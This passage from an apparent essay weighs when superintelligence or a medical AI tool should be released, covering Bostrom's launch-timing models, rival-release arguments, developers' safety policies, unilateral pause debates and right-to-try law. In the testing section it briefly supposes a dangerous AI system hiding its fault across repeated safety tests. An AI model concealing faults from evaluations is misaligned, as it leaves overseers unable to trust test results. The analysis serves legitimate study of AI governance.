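which means when x is below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. If a successful launch had a 10% chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the limit would be about 77%. So people who doubt that AI will cure ageing can still get a high limit if they think there is some chance of it. But the calculation compares launching only with never launching, and hardly anyone has to choose between those two.

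### How long to wait

In the next model, safety work reduces the risk each year. Suppose the risk is 50% and a year's work removes a twentieth of it, or 2.5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait lowers people's chance of a very long life by only 1.25 points. That is less than the 2.5 points gained, so waiting is better. If the risk is 20%, a year's work removes only 1 point and the wait takes away 2, so it is better to launch. The two options are equally good at a risk of about 32%.

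Bostrom gives a general formula for the best wait in years:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the starting risk, m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the rate of safety progress, r, is −ln(1 − g). If the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now.

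| Starting risk | 1% of the risk removed each year | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Now | Now | Now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Now | Now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while safety improves little.

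If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch on the person-affecting view is after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%. People alive today would then have an average of 774 years left, compared with 700 if the launch were today. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to about 4%, but only 29% of people alive today would live to see the launch, and the average would fall to about 414 years. On the impersonal view, the extra safety would easily be worth the wait. The person-affecting view favors the earlier launch because most of the people who would benefit from more caution are not born yet.

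Bostrom then changes other assumptions. Discounting future years at 3% makes the very long lives count for less and lengthens the 8.8-year wait to about 15 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the wait drops to about 6 years. Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Allowing for a typical degree of this caution raises the wait to about 9 years. None of these changes leads to a wait of many decades here. But nobody knows the starting risk or the rate of progress, and the table shows how much the wait depends on them.

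The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in 2024. In his model, which Bostrom summarises, AI speeds up economic growth but brings the same chance of extinction every year it runs, and a planner decides how long to run it. The planner's decision depends greatly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If it shrinks quickly, the planner stops early, because rich people gain little from more growth and have a good life to lose. If AI also helps people live longer, the planner accepts far more risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Jones's planner can end the danger by switching AI off, whereas in Bostrom's model all the danger comes at the launch, which nobody can undo.

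### Why the pause should come late

Safety work probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before superintelligence is possible, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the time before this point Phase 1, and divides the time after it into four parts:

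- Phase 2a lasts weeks or months, and safety improves very quickly.
- Phase 2b lasts about a year, with fast but slower progress.
- Phase 2c lasts several years, with progress back at roughly its earlier rate.
- Phase 2d goes on indefinitely, with very slow progress.

Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and that safety work removes it at 90% a year for three months and then at 50% a year for another year. After those 15 months the risk is under 6%, while about 3% of people have died of other causes. If progress then slows to 5% a year, another year of waiting would remove only about 0.3 percentage points of risk, so it is time to launch. These numbers are invented, but they show why a pause at this stage can be worthwhile even if the same pause five years earlier would achieve little.

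Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause after the system is ready lasts between a few months and a few years. If a decision-maker could also control how fast the system arrived, speeding up Phase 1 would often be best in the model, because the period of quick safety gains would start sooner.

The second half of this advice has more support than the first. Speeding up helps only if the quick gains come, and if they don't, the developer can't recover the years it skipped. Researchers might also need those years to learn what to look for in the finished system. The model leaves out this possibility, since its later phases go equally well however short Phase 1 was.

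Conditions outside the laboratory also affect how long a pause is best. Waiting becomes more dangerous if AI just short of superintelligence helps people make biological weapons or start wars, and safer if ordinary medicine improves. Bostrom imagines learning that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. People would then be no more likely to die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than they are now during a wait of less than ten years.

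### Letting test results decide

In Bostrom's testing model, unlike the cases discussed so far, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. When the system first becomes ready, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the true risk. Each time that risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. For example, a system with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 40% chance of failing the test.

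The average of the seven starting risks is 50%. By the first test, safety work has reduced it to 40%. If the system passes, the estimate drops to 24%, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64%. If the system passes the first test and safety work then cuts the risk by another fifth, a second pass lowers the estimate to about 13%.

A computer then works backwards from a distant date to find the best decision at intervals of about 18 days, comparing launching with waiting for each possible set of test results so far. This produces a policy for which results justify a launch. The policy does better than any date fixed in advance, because a fixed date has to suit all seven possible systems and so comes too soon for the dangerous ones and too late for the safe ones. Under the policy, a system launches early if it keeps passing its tests and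 waits if it keeps failing. As before, the information from the tests has no value if the people in charge would launch whatever the results.

Bostrom finds only a small percentage gain from testing, partly because the tests in his model are infrequent and weak. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so one result barely separates them. The model may still overstate the value of testing, because it assumes a dangerous system has a new chance of failing each time. A system that hid its fault in one test might well hide it in the next, and a run of passes would then be much weaker evidence of safety.

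### Future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the attitude of Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He is shocked that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make people care about the far future, now leaves future people out of the calculation. Bostrom says so openly in the paper, but Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets him publish a case for speed while denying that he recommends it. Häggström worries that politicians and AI executives will take the paper literally, and singles out Dario Amodei, whom he considers highly motivated to press ahead.

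Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and it is worth working out what each part implies. That is a normal way to do philosophy, and his 2003 paper did the same for the impersonal view. But a reader who gives even modest weight to future generations can't use the recommended waits unchanged, because that weight always favours more safety.

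Häggström also objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. Still, his guess is at least as plausible as the assumption that everyone wants to maximise their expected years. Overruling people who would refuse the trade, for their own good, would be extreme paternalism.

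Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a launch would impose the risk on everyone, whether or not they agreed to it. Häggström accepts that requiring all eight billion people to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of them.

A delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk of a launch. A majority vote for a pause would overrule them, just as a vote for a launch would overrule the cautious. People who lose a vote on a pause can campaign for another one, though some will die first, but a failed launch would be irreversible because nobody would be left to vote. This seems a good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a temporary pause.

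### A risk to everyone or certain death for most

Suppose somebody offered to kill 97% of humanity, chosen at random, and let the other 3% live for another 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than today's 40. The go/no-go calculation gives the same value to this offer and to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, and Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of people who die. Almost everyone would find the offer monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the launch is even worse, because the offer would leave survivors who could rebuild.

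Bostrom replies that the calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that such a launch may still be unacceptable. This is a fair reply, but his later models, which add some of what the calculation leaves out, have the same problem at lower risks. By the model's standards, launching at a 32% risk is equivalent to killing 32% of people for the benefit of the rest.

He also suggests that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This argument relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and it defends a government that declines to ban AI better than a company that launches it. If the AI killed everyone, the company would have done harm by Philippa Foot's definition, because it started the chain of events that led to the deaths.

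His other reply is that the random killings would leave people with very unequal lives, while a launch gives everyone the same fate. Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, but applying that concern here means counting the survival of a few as a drawback. Most people would not find that persuasive when the alternative is extinction.

### Who gains from an early launch

People have an average of 40 years left to live, but the number varies widely. A commenter on *Too Soon*, a LessWrong post about a death, points out that rushing improves the odds for older people but risks the lives of their children and grandchildren.

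In Bostrom's formula, the best launch date depends heavily on how long a person expects to live. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Someone who expects to live ten more years does best if the launch is today, and the same is true at any starting risk below about 66%. Someone who expects to live another 60 years does best if the launch waits almost 15 years, until the risk has fallen to 23%. No launch date is best for both, and treating humanity as a single patient whose best choice is the average hides this conflict.

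Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. This is a reason to hurry if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should. He also considers the opposite view, that a life is complete at about 70, so people who die younger have the strongest claim to more years. That would favour much longer waits, because a failed launch would deprive the young of a normal lifespan while the old would have little to lose. But he thinks this view rests on confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

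His rejection of the full-cup view is convincing, but the argument about the worst off also assumes that these people would get the new treatments. If rich people got the treatments decades earlier, the poor would face the same risk of death from a launch and a much smaller chance of benefiting.

### Other ways to live longer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, deny that humanity has to choose between this operation and death. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they urge people to speed up other ways of helping those alive today. They write that someone uncomfortable living at high altitude should find a path down the mountain instead of jumping off a cliff.

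The comparison understates the problem, since dying is much worse than discomfort. Still, other routes change the numbers substantially. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years to 80, the launch threshold in Bostrom's formula would fall from a 32% risk to 18%, again assuming 5% progress a year. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would grow from about 9 years to 19. Bostrom models such improvements but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and the urgency of superintelligence depends heavily on that likelihood.

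### The fear of a permanent pause

The option to release later has value only if somebody eventually uses it. In a 2023 interview described in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom said it was unlikely but possible that people would become so worried about AI that they never built superintelligence, which he thought would be a tragedy.

His 2026 paper explains how a short pause could become permanent. A swimmer who means to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute, and the world could likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived. This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will do better by waiting, and by the time they are old, younger people will have replaced them.

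*Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes a reply that delaying too long is a less serious mistake than a failed launch: "If we overshoot, we have a thousand years to correct that." A failed launch leaves no time for correction. The argument is strong when applied to humanity as a whole, but not when applied to people alive today, who would all be dead long before the thousand years were up.

Even on the impersonal view, the chance of a permanent pause counts against waiting. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. If never having superintelligence were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 11%. But humanity could have a long and good future without superintelligence, so the acceptable chance is higher, perhaps much higher.

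The risk that a pause stops AI for good also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely if a leading developer uses its lead to pause, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban could last longest, because nobody could continue elsewhere. He also lists ways a pause could make an eventual launch more dangerous. Work might move into secret military projects, or computer chips might keep improving during the pause, allowing AI to advance suddenly when it ended. A pause that came too early might also make people unwilling to pause again when it would help most.

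These dangers are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some are easier to avoid than others. For example, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle. If the pause ended automatically unless both governments renewed it, it could not continue just because they had put off a decision to end it.

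## When another developer would release anyway

A developer that holds a system back may lose customers to a competitor. People in the AI industry often argue that if a rival will release a similar system anyway, one company's extra tests protect nobody, and the company loses influence to a rival that may care less about safety.

Suppose the triage company is considering a 12-week test, and a rival is three weeks from selling a tool that works equally well and shares any hidden fault. The company could argue that hospitals will buy the rival's tool in week three, so a fault would kill the same number of patients whether or not the company tests.

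### How a rival changes the loss from waiting

The rival also makes waiting much less harmful. If the tool is sound and has no competitor, a 12-week delay leads to 120 deaths, assuming full use. If hospitals can get an equally good tool after three weeks, the delay leads to only 30, because patients can then benefit from the rival's tool. Lower uptake would reduce both figures in the same proportion.

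A developer can't claim both that rivals will supply an equally good tool if it waits and that its own delay is deadly. If such a tool is already on sale everywhere, waiting harms no patients, and the company loses only sales and influence.

A company that is unsure about its rival can weight both claims by how likely they are. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival arrives in week three and a 30% chance that nobody arrives within the 12 weeks, the expected loss is 57 lives (70% of 30 plus 30% of 120). But it has to use the same forecast throughout. It can't assume that a rival is certain to arrive when it estimates what the test would achieve, and then assume that none will when it counts the patients who are waiting.

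### The excuse that it makes no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. One missing bean is too little for a villager to notice, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that we should count a tiny harm as a fraction of a harm, not as nothing.

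That argument works against a company whose product adds slightly to a large problem, but not against one whose rival would do the whole harm in its place. Glover treated the second case separately and thought the excuse was stronger there, although people who use it tend to forget side effects, such as the example they set.

Derek Parfit offered another reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person's shot changed whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that nobody did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Two companies that release the same faulty tool are in this position. But if one company is certain that the other will release whatever happens, both are at fault by Parfit's principle, though the principle doesn't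 show that the first would save anyone by holding back.

Some philosophers think a person can be responsible without making any difference. In Bernard Williams's 1973 example, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone more enthusiastic. Williams denied that this settles whether George should take the job, because George is responsible for what he does himself in a way that he isn't for what his replacement does. Christopher Kutz later argued that people who deliberately take part in a joint project share responsibility for the harm it does, even if it would have happened without them. This idea of complicity fits an engineer who joins a reckless project better than a competing company, since rivals aren't working towards a common goal.

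The most useful reply for a developer is that even a chance of changing the outcome matters. Shelly Kagan imagined a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers change nothing by buying a chicken, but one in 25 triggers an order for another crate, so each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average. A developer is rarely certain what its rival will do. If there is some chance that its own decision will change the outcome, it should multiply that chance by the number of lives at stake rather than treat it as zero.

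### When testing still matters

The no-difference argument is strongest when the rival's system is identical, which it rarely is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, the way each one builds it "matters enormously". For example, the risk of misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

A careful developer can use this as a reason to hurry. Suppose the triage company puts the chance of a fatal fault at 10% for its own tool and 20% for the rival's, and hospitals will keep whichever tool they get first. Releasing now leads to 200 deaths from the fault on average, while letting the rival go first leads to 400. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the two estimates, and the rival may believe its own tool is the one with the 10% risk. A company that skips its tests to get ahead of a less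 careful competitor also gives up some of the evidence that it is more careful. The company doesn't need to release first if hospitals would later switch to a tool with published test results.

A test can be worth running even if the rival's tool is identical, as long as the company shares what it finds. Suppose, as before, that the fault kills 40 people a week for 50 weeks before anyone notices. The rival releases in week three, and in week 12 the company's test finds the fault and the company warns every hospital. By then 360 people have died, but the warning prevents the other 1,640 deaths. With a 10% chance of a fault and a test that is certain to find it, the test saves 164 lives on average, against 27 lost to the three-week delay (90% of 30). Even a test that catches only 60% of faults would save about 98. The test saves these lives only if the company is willing to publish a fault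 in a tool very like its own and hospitals act on the warning.

The rival may also be watching the company. Suppose now both companies are ready to release today, and each could first run an eight-week test that is certain to find the fault. The table gives the average number of deaths for each pair of decisions.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases today |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | 72 | 200 |
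| Company releases today | 200 | 200 |

If the rival is going to release today, the company's choice makes no difference to patients. The rival can reason the same way about the company. But if both test, they save an average of 128 more lives than if either releases today. If each expects the other to release, both will release, and each can then cite the other's release as proof that it had no choice.

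Suppose the company thinks there is a 25% chance that if it publicly promises to test, its rival will do the same. The promise would then save 32 lives on average. If the rival doesn't follow, patients lose nothing, because they will be using the rival's tool. Amodei hopes for this kind of influence when he writes of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

Being overtaken can still do harm beyond lost sales. A company with no customers can't pay for safety research, and governments may stop listening to it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical essay, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A developer that relies on this argument should say what it expects to do with its influence, and how much of that influence it would lose by delaying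 release eight or twelve weeks.

### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

A rival's system replaces a withheld one only for people who can get it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically for AI that helps both attackers and defenders, for example by finding weaknesses in software. A developer can keep such a system on its own servers or publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

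If the developer withholds the model, attackers and defenders both look for a substitute. A state agency or a criminal gang may steal one, train one on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign release. Volunteers who maintain widely used software often have none of these options. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at random, with a constant substitution rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. In the paper's main example, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average.

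Commey then adds up how long each group has a substitute while the developer withholds its model, discounting later years at a rate ρ. The total is

λ / [ρ × (λ + ρ)].

With ρ at 0.35, this comes to about 2.09 discounted years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. The total rises with λ, so withholding favours adversaries exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders. Release would give both groups the model at once. After one year without it, adversaries would have had a 61% chance of finding a substitute and defenders a 50% chance, so release raises the chance of having access at that point by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

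Commey argues that this is not necessarily enough reason to publish the weights. Attackers with little skill or money would probably never find a substitute, so release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. The model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence, and defenders gain only if they use it. Nobody can recall the weights after people have downloaded them.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose the benefits of release, minus its other harms, would offset 40% of the damage that sophisticated adversaries could do with the AI. Release is then better only if more than 60% of that damage would happen anyway. In Commey's model that share is λ/(λ + ρ), so the adversaries' substitution rate must be above 0.525 a year, an average wait of less than 1.9 years for a substitute. But if misuse by unskilled attackers is bad enough, withholding is better however fast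 sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with removable safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping control of the model in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Keeping control did best in 32.3% of cases when Commey widened the range and in 7.7% when he narrowed it. Because its inputs are illustrative, Commey's model is mainly useful for showing what a developer would have to measure.

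The triage tool has no adversaries, but withholding it would also make some patients wait longer than others. If half the hospitals can't afford the rival's tool, their patients wait the full 12 weeks while the rest wait three. In that case 75 patients die because of the delay instead of 30, and 60 of the 75 are in the poorer hospitals.

### What company policies say about rivals

The largest developers' safety policies address what happens when a rival releases a risky system. OpenAI's policy on the most serious risks is its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still "the foundation" of its approach. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced a clause about competitors: if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had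 changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards "more protective".

OpenAI's use of the no-difference argument is fairly careful. It applies only after a rival has released a system, so a forecast that one will do so isn't enough, and OpenAI has to ask how much risk its own system would add. The main weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

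Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

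Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, warns that if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

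The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and that earlier versions already said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Still, the two companies' clauses would work differently when nobody is sure what the others are doing. OpenAI keeps its requirements until it has evidence that a rival is behaving worse, while Anthropic adopts the industry-wide recommendations only when it has evidence that rivals are behaving equally well. If every company used Anthropic's rule, each could be willing to follow the recommendations but wait for another to start.

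Semafor reports that Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive both suggested no single company could slow development unless regulators stepped in.

Anthropic has nevertheless held products back on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei still opposes a pause in development. How much users lose by waiting for the new models depends on how good the alternatives are, including models that other companies still sell.

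### The debate over unilateral pauses

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* started a dispute over whether a company that fears AI could kill everyone should unilaterally stop building it. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies must stop and their worried employees must quit, even if everyone else carries on.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause (Plan A), but thinks it probably won't happen and that much of our chance of a good outcome lies in a fallback, Plan C. In Plan C, the careful companies build up a lead, use it to make their most powerful system safe, and release that system just before less careful rivals catch up. Mowshowitz agrees that the world may have to rely on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest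 point. Alexander also argues that telling these companies to stop ruins the chances of carrying out Plan C. Mowshowitz isn't certain, but he expects reasonable calls to stop to help even Plan C on balance.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that monitoring and delay are expensive, so companies can afford them only while they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he says, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he thinks a pause today would waste the lead. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, which opens by inviting readers to apply for jobs there, but Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

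That fits Bostrom's advice to pause late, when each month of safety work achieves more. Decker's supporting example is weaker. He calls it silly that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, but whether the decision was reasonable depends on what OpenAI could have known then. He also argues that nobody will ever prove an AI system safe, so a pause would in effect be permanent. This is a good objection to a pause that ends only with proof of safety, but a pause can end under other conditions.

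The size of the lead matters to both sides. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month to spend on safety when the time comes. If so, even a brief pause now could use up the whole lead, but Plan C would also allow very little safety work.

Others object to Plan C on principle. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, appeals in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) to a rule he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that we should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Plan C fails this test, he argues, because any company can believe that it is the responsible one and has to get there first. He thinks the plan amounts in practice to the cruder demand that America race to dominate AI.

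Alexander answered with an analogy to war, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). He said that war is evil, but that he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally or good people to desert its army. Pace replies with the analogy of a company that works on AI safety and then decides to build a doomsday device, on the grounds that a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding. A careful company's superintelligence might endanger everyone, whereas a Ukrainian victory would not in itself do so. Alexander's comparison therefore works only if the careful company would be substantially less likely than its competitor to cause a catastrophe, so the argument again depends on the percentages in the triage example.

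*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) objects that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one leading company stops its frontier training runs and moves the staff to safety research and products. It defines the pause to suit its own organisation, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and resumes training if the others don't follow. The company risks part of its lead for a chance of a much wider pause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes something similar for countries. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the offer is serious, try very hard to negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race.

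Alexander also supports an agreement among the most careful companies to pause, so he and Irving differ mainly over who should move first. Irving doesn't think it would be easier to persuade a company to promise to pause if others do, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan has a similar problem, since the company that pauses first must eventually judge whether anyone has followed. It could make that judgment easier by announcing at the start how long it will wait and what it will count as a response.

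## When patients consent to AI that has not been fully tested

A developer that keeps testing, whatever its rivals do, also delays access for patients who might prefer to take the risk. Consent can make a large moral difference. An operation that is part of a surgeon's job would be an assault without the patient's permission. Similarly, a competent adult with few options may accept a dangerous treatment that nobody would have the right to impose on her.

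A right to try is a patient's legal or moral claim to use treatments that regulators have not approved. Applied to AI, it would let some patients use a system before testing is finished, even if a general release would be premature.

### Flanigan's case for self-medication

*Three arguments against prescription requirements* (Flanigan, 2012) compares two people with diabetes. Debbie's doctor recommends insulin, but she prefers diet and exercise. Danny wants insulin, but his doctor recommends diet and exercise. Debbie may refuse insulin, and her doctor may not force or trick her into taking it, but Danny can't legally get it without a prescription.

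Flanigan thinks every good reason for respecting Debbie's choice applies to Danny's too. Patients tend to do better when they make the decisions, and they know better than their doctors what suits their lives as a whole. They also have authority over their own bodies, even when they choose badly.

One reply is that a right to refuse something doesn't include a right to have it. You can decline to join a club without being entitled to join. Flanigan accepts this, but argues that informed consent covers more than a right not to be touched. Doctors must also tell patients the truth about their condition, even when a lie would make them happier, and this duty makes sense only if the decision belongs to the patient. Danny also wants only for the state to let a willing pharmacist sell him insulin, not for anyone to give it to him free.

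Her evidence about results is weaker. She cites a study by Peltzman in which middle-income countries that enforced prescription rules had 50 to 100% more deaths from poisoning than those that didn't. But Japan and Argentina, which enforced the rules, differ in many other ways from Thailand and Colombia, which didn't. Critics say her principle would also rule out seat-belt laws and the protections for volunteers in medical research. The research protections are harder to give up, because researchers usually understand the risks much better than the volunteers.

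Danny's example also avoids the hardest problem, which is how a patient can consent when little is known about the product. Doctors have used insulin for a century, so a pharmacist can tell him what it is likely to do. Flanigan says in the 2012 paper that she isn't arguing against testing experimental drugs before sale, although she does argue against it in her later book. Extending the argument to untested products is a big step, because there is much less to tell the patient.

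### Abigail Burroughs and the law

Abigail Burroughs died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. Her oncologist had suggested the drug cetuximab, but it was available only in trials for colon cancer. The FDA approved it for her kind of cancer in 2006. Her father's organisation, the Abigail Alliance, sued the agency, claiming dying patients had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed Phase 1, the first stage of testing on people. A panel of appeal judges ruled for the Alliance in 2006 by two votes to one, but the full court reversed the decision in August 2007 by eight votes to two. It found no such right "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", according to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

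The court ruled on the constitutional claim and left the moral one open. The government's lawyers, Clement, Bucholtz and colleagues, gave a reason for caution that bears on both claims in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*. Phase 1 trials usually involve only 20 to 80 people and mainly examine doses and side effects. Only 5% of the cancer drugs that enter trials are eventually approved. Campaigners can tell Burroughs's story because cetuximab turned out to work. Patients whom the rules kept away from a useless or poisonous drug are as hard to name as the people in the invisible graveyard.

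Patients could already ask for unapproved drugs through expanded access, an FDA programme for people who have no comparable treatment and can't join a trial. FactCheck.org reports in *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) that the agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests, or 99%, in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. An FDA official testified in 2016 that the agency usually granted emergency requests immediately by phone and took a median of four days to process the others.

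These figures leave out patients whose requests never reached the FDA because the company refused to supply the drug. *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie, 2021), an analysis for Congress, notes that nobody knows how many there are. One chief executive who refused said that helping individuals could delay the approval that hundreds or thousands of other patients were waiting for.

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 removed the need for FDA permission and ethics board review, but it didn't require companies to grant patients' requests. Montana passed a more permissive law in 2025.

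| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act (2018) | Montana's law (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Patients with a serious disease, no comparable treatment and no place in a trial | Patients with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial | Patients who have considered approved treatments and have a provider's recommendation |
| Testing needed first | Phase 1 may still be under way | Phase 1 complete, with development continuing | Phase 1 complete |
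| Who must agree, besides the patient and doctor | The company, the FDA and an ethics board | The company | The company and a state-authorised review board |
| Consent | Under the federal rules for research on people | In writing, but the Act doesn't define it | In writing or on a recording, with the best, worst and most likely outcomes |

### Whether the right to try has helped

Few companies have used the 2018 Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs up to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. It doesn't give the number of patients. President Trump has said that the law saved thousands of lives, but when FactCheck.org asked for evidence, the White House supplied none. The Goldwater Institute, the free-market group that campaigned for the law, told FactCheck.org that it can't track how many people have used it.

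Doctors seem to prefer expanded access, the older route, to Right to Try. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try. One reason may be that the FDA has confidential results from other patients and can ask for a safer treatment plan before it approves a request. A patient who bypasses the FDA loses the help of the only party that may know about side effects seen elsewhere.

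The Act probably did some good indirectly. Alison Bateman-House, a critic of the law, and Jeffrey Singer, who supported it, told FactCheck.org that the campaign made more people aware of expanded access. Singer also said it pushed the FDA to simplify the application, which now takes about 45 minutes.

Regulators, and therefore later patients, have learned very little from the people who took risks under the Act. The FDA may not count a patient's bad outcome against a drug unless the information is critical to judging the drug's safety, and in its reviews it didn't use outcomes from any of the 21 drugs.

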